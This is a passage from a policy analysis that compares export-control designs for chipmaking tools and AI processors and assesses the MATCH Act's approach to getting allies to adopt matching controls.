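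| Enforceability | Good if members police their own companies | Strong against large companies, weaker against smugglers | Strong before delivery, weaker afterwards |
| Cost to partners | Lost sales, which members can agree to share | Lost sales and possible retaliation, with little say | Investment, security checks and greater dependence |
| Durability | High while members see the same threat | Falls as companies replace American technology | Low if each administration rewrites the terms |

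An agreement among suppliers is the best design for chipmaking tools. Only a few countries need to join, and their customs officers and licensing staff can enforce the rules. Without those countries, American controls on etching and deposition tools would mostly shift sales to foreign competitors. Applying American law to foreign companies is faster and is useful in an emergency or against a supplier that refuses to cooperate, but using it routinely gives companies a reason to remove American technology from their products.

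Conditional access suits AI processors because American companies still design nearly all of the best ones. It would work better with published standards, so that a country could qualify for more chips by passing inspections. Location checks could support such standards, but they would not determine who may rent a chip or what a government may do with it.

The MATCH Act combines two of these designs by backing a request for allied controls with a threat to apply American law. Faisal reports that the negotiated version gives allies 150 days instead of the 240 in the House committee's text. The threat may produce matching laws quickly, but it would not make the Dutch and Japanese governments want to enforce them. An offer to share the losses and keep American chip sales to China under equally strict limits would give them a better reason to enforce the laws.
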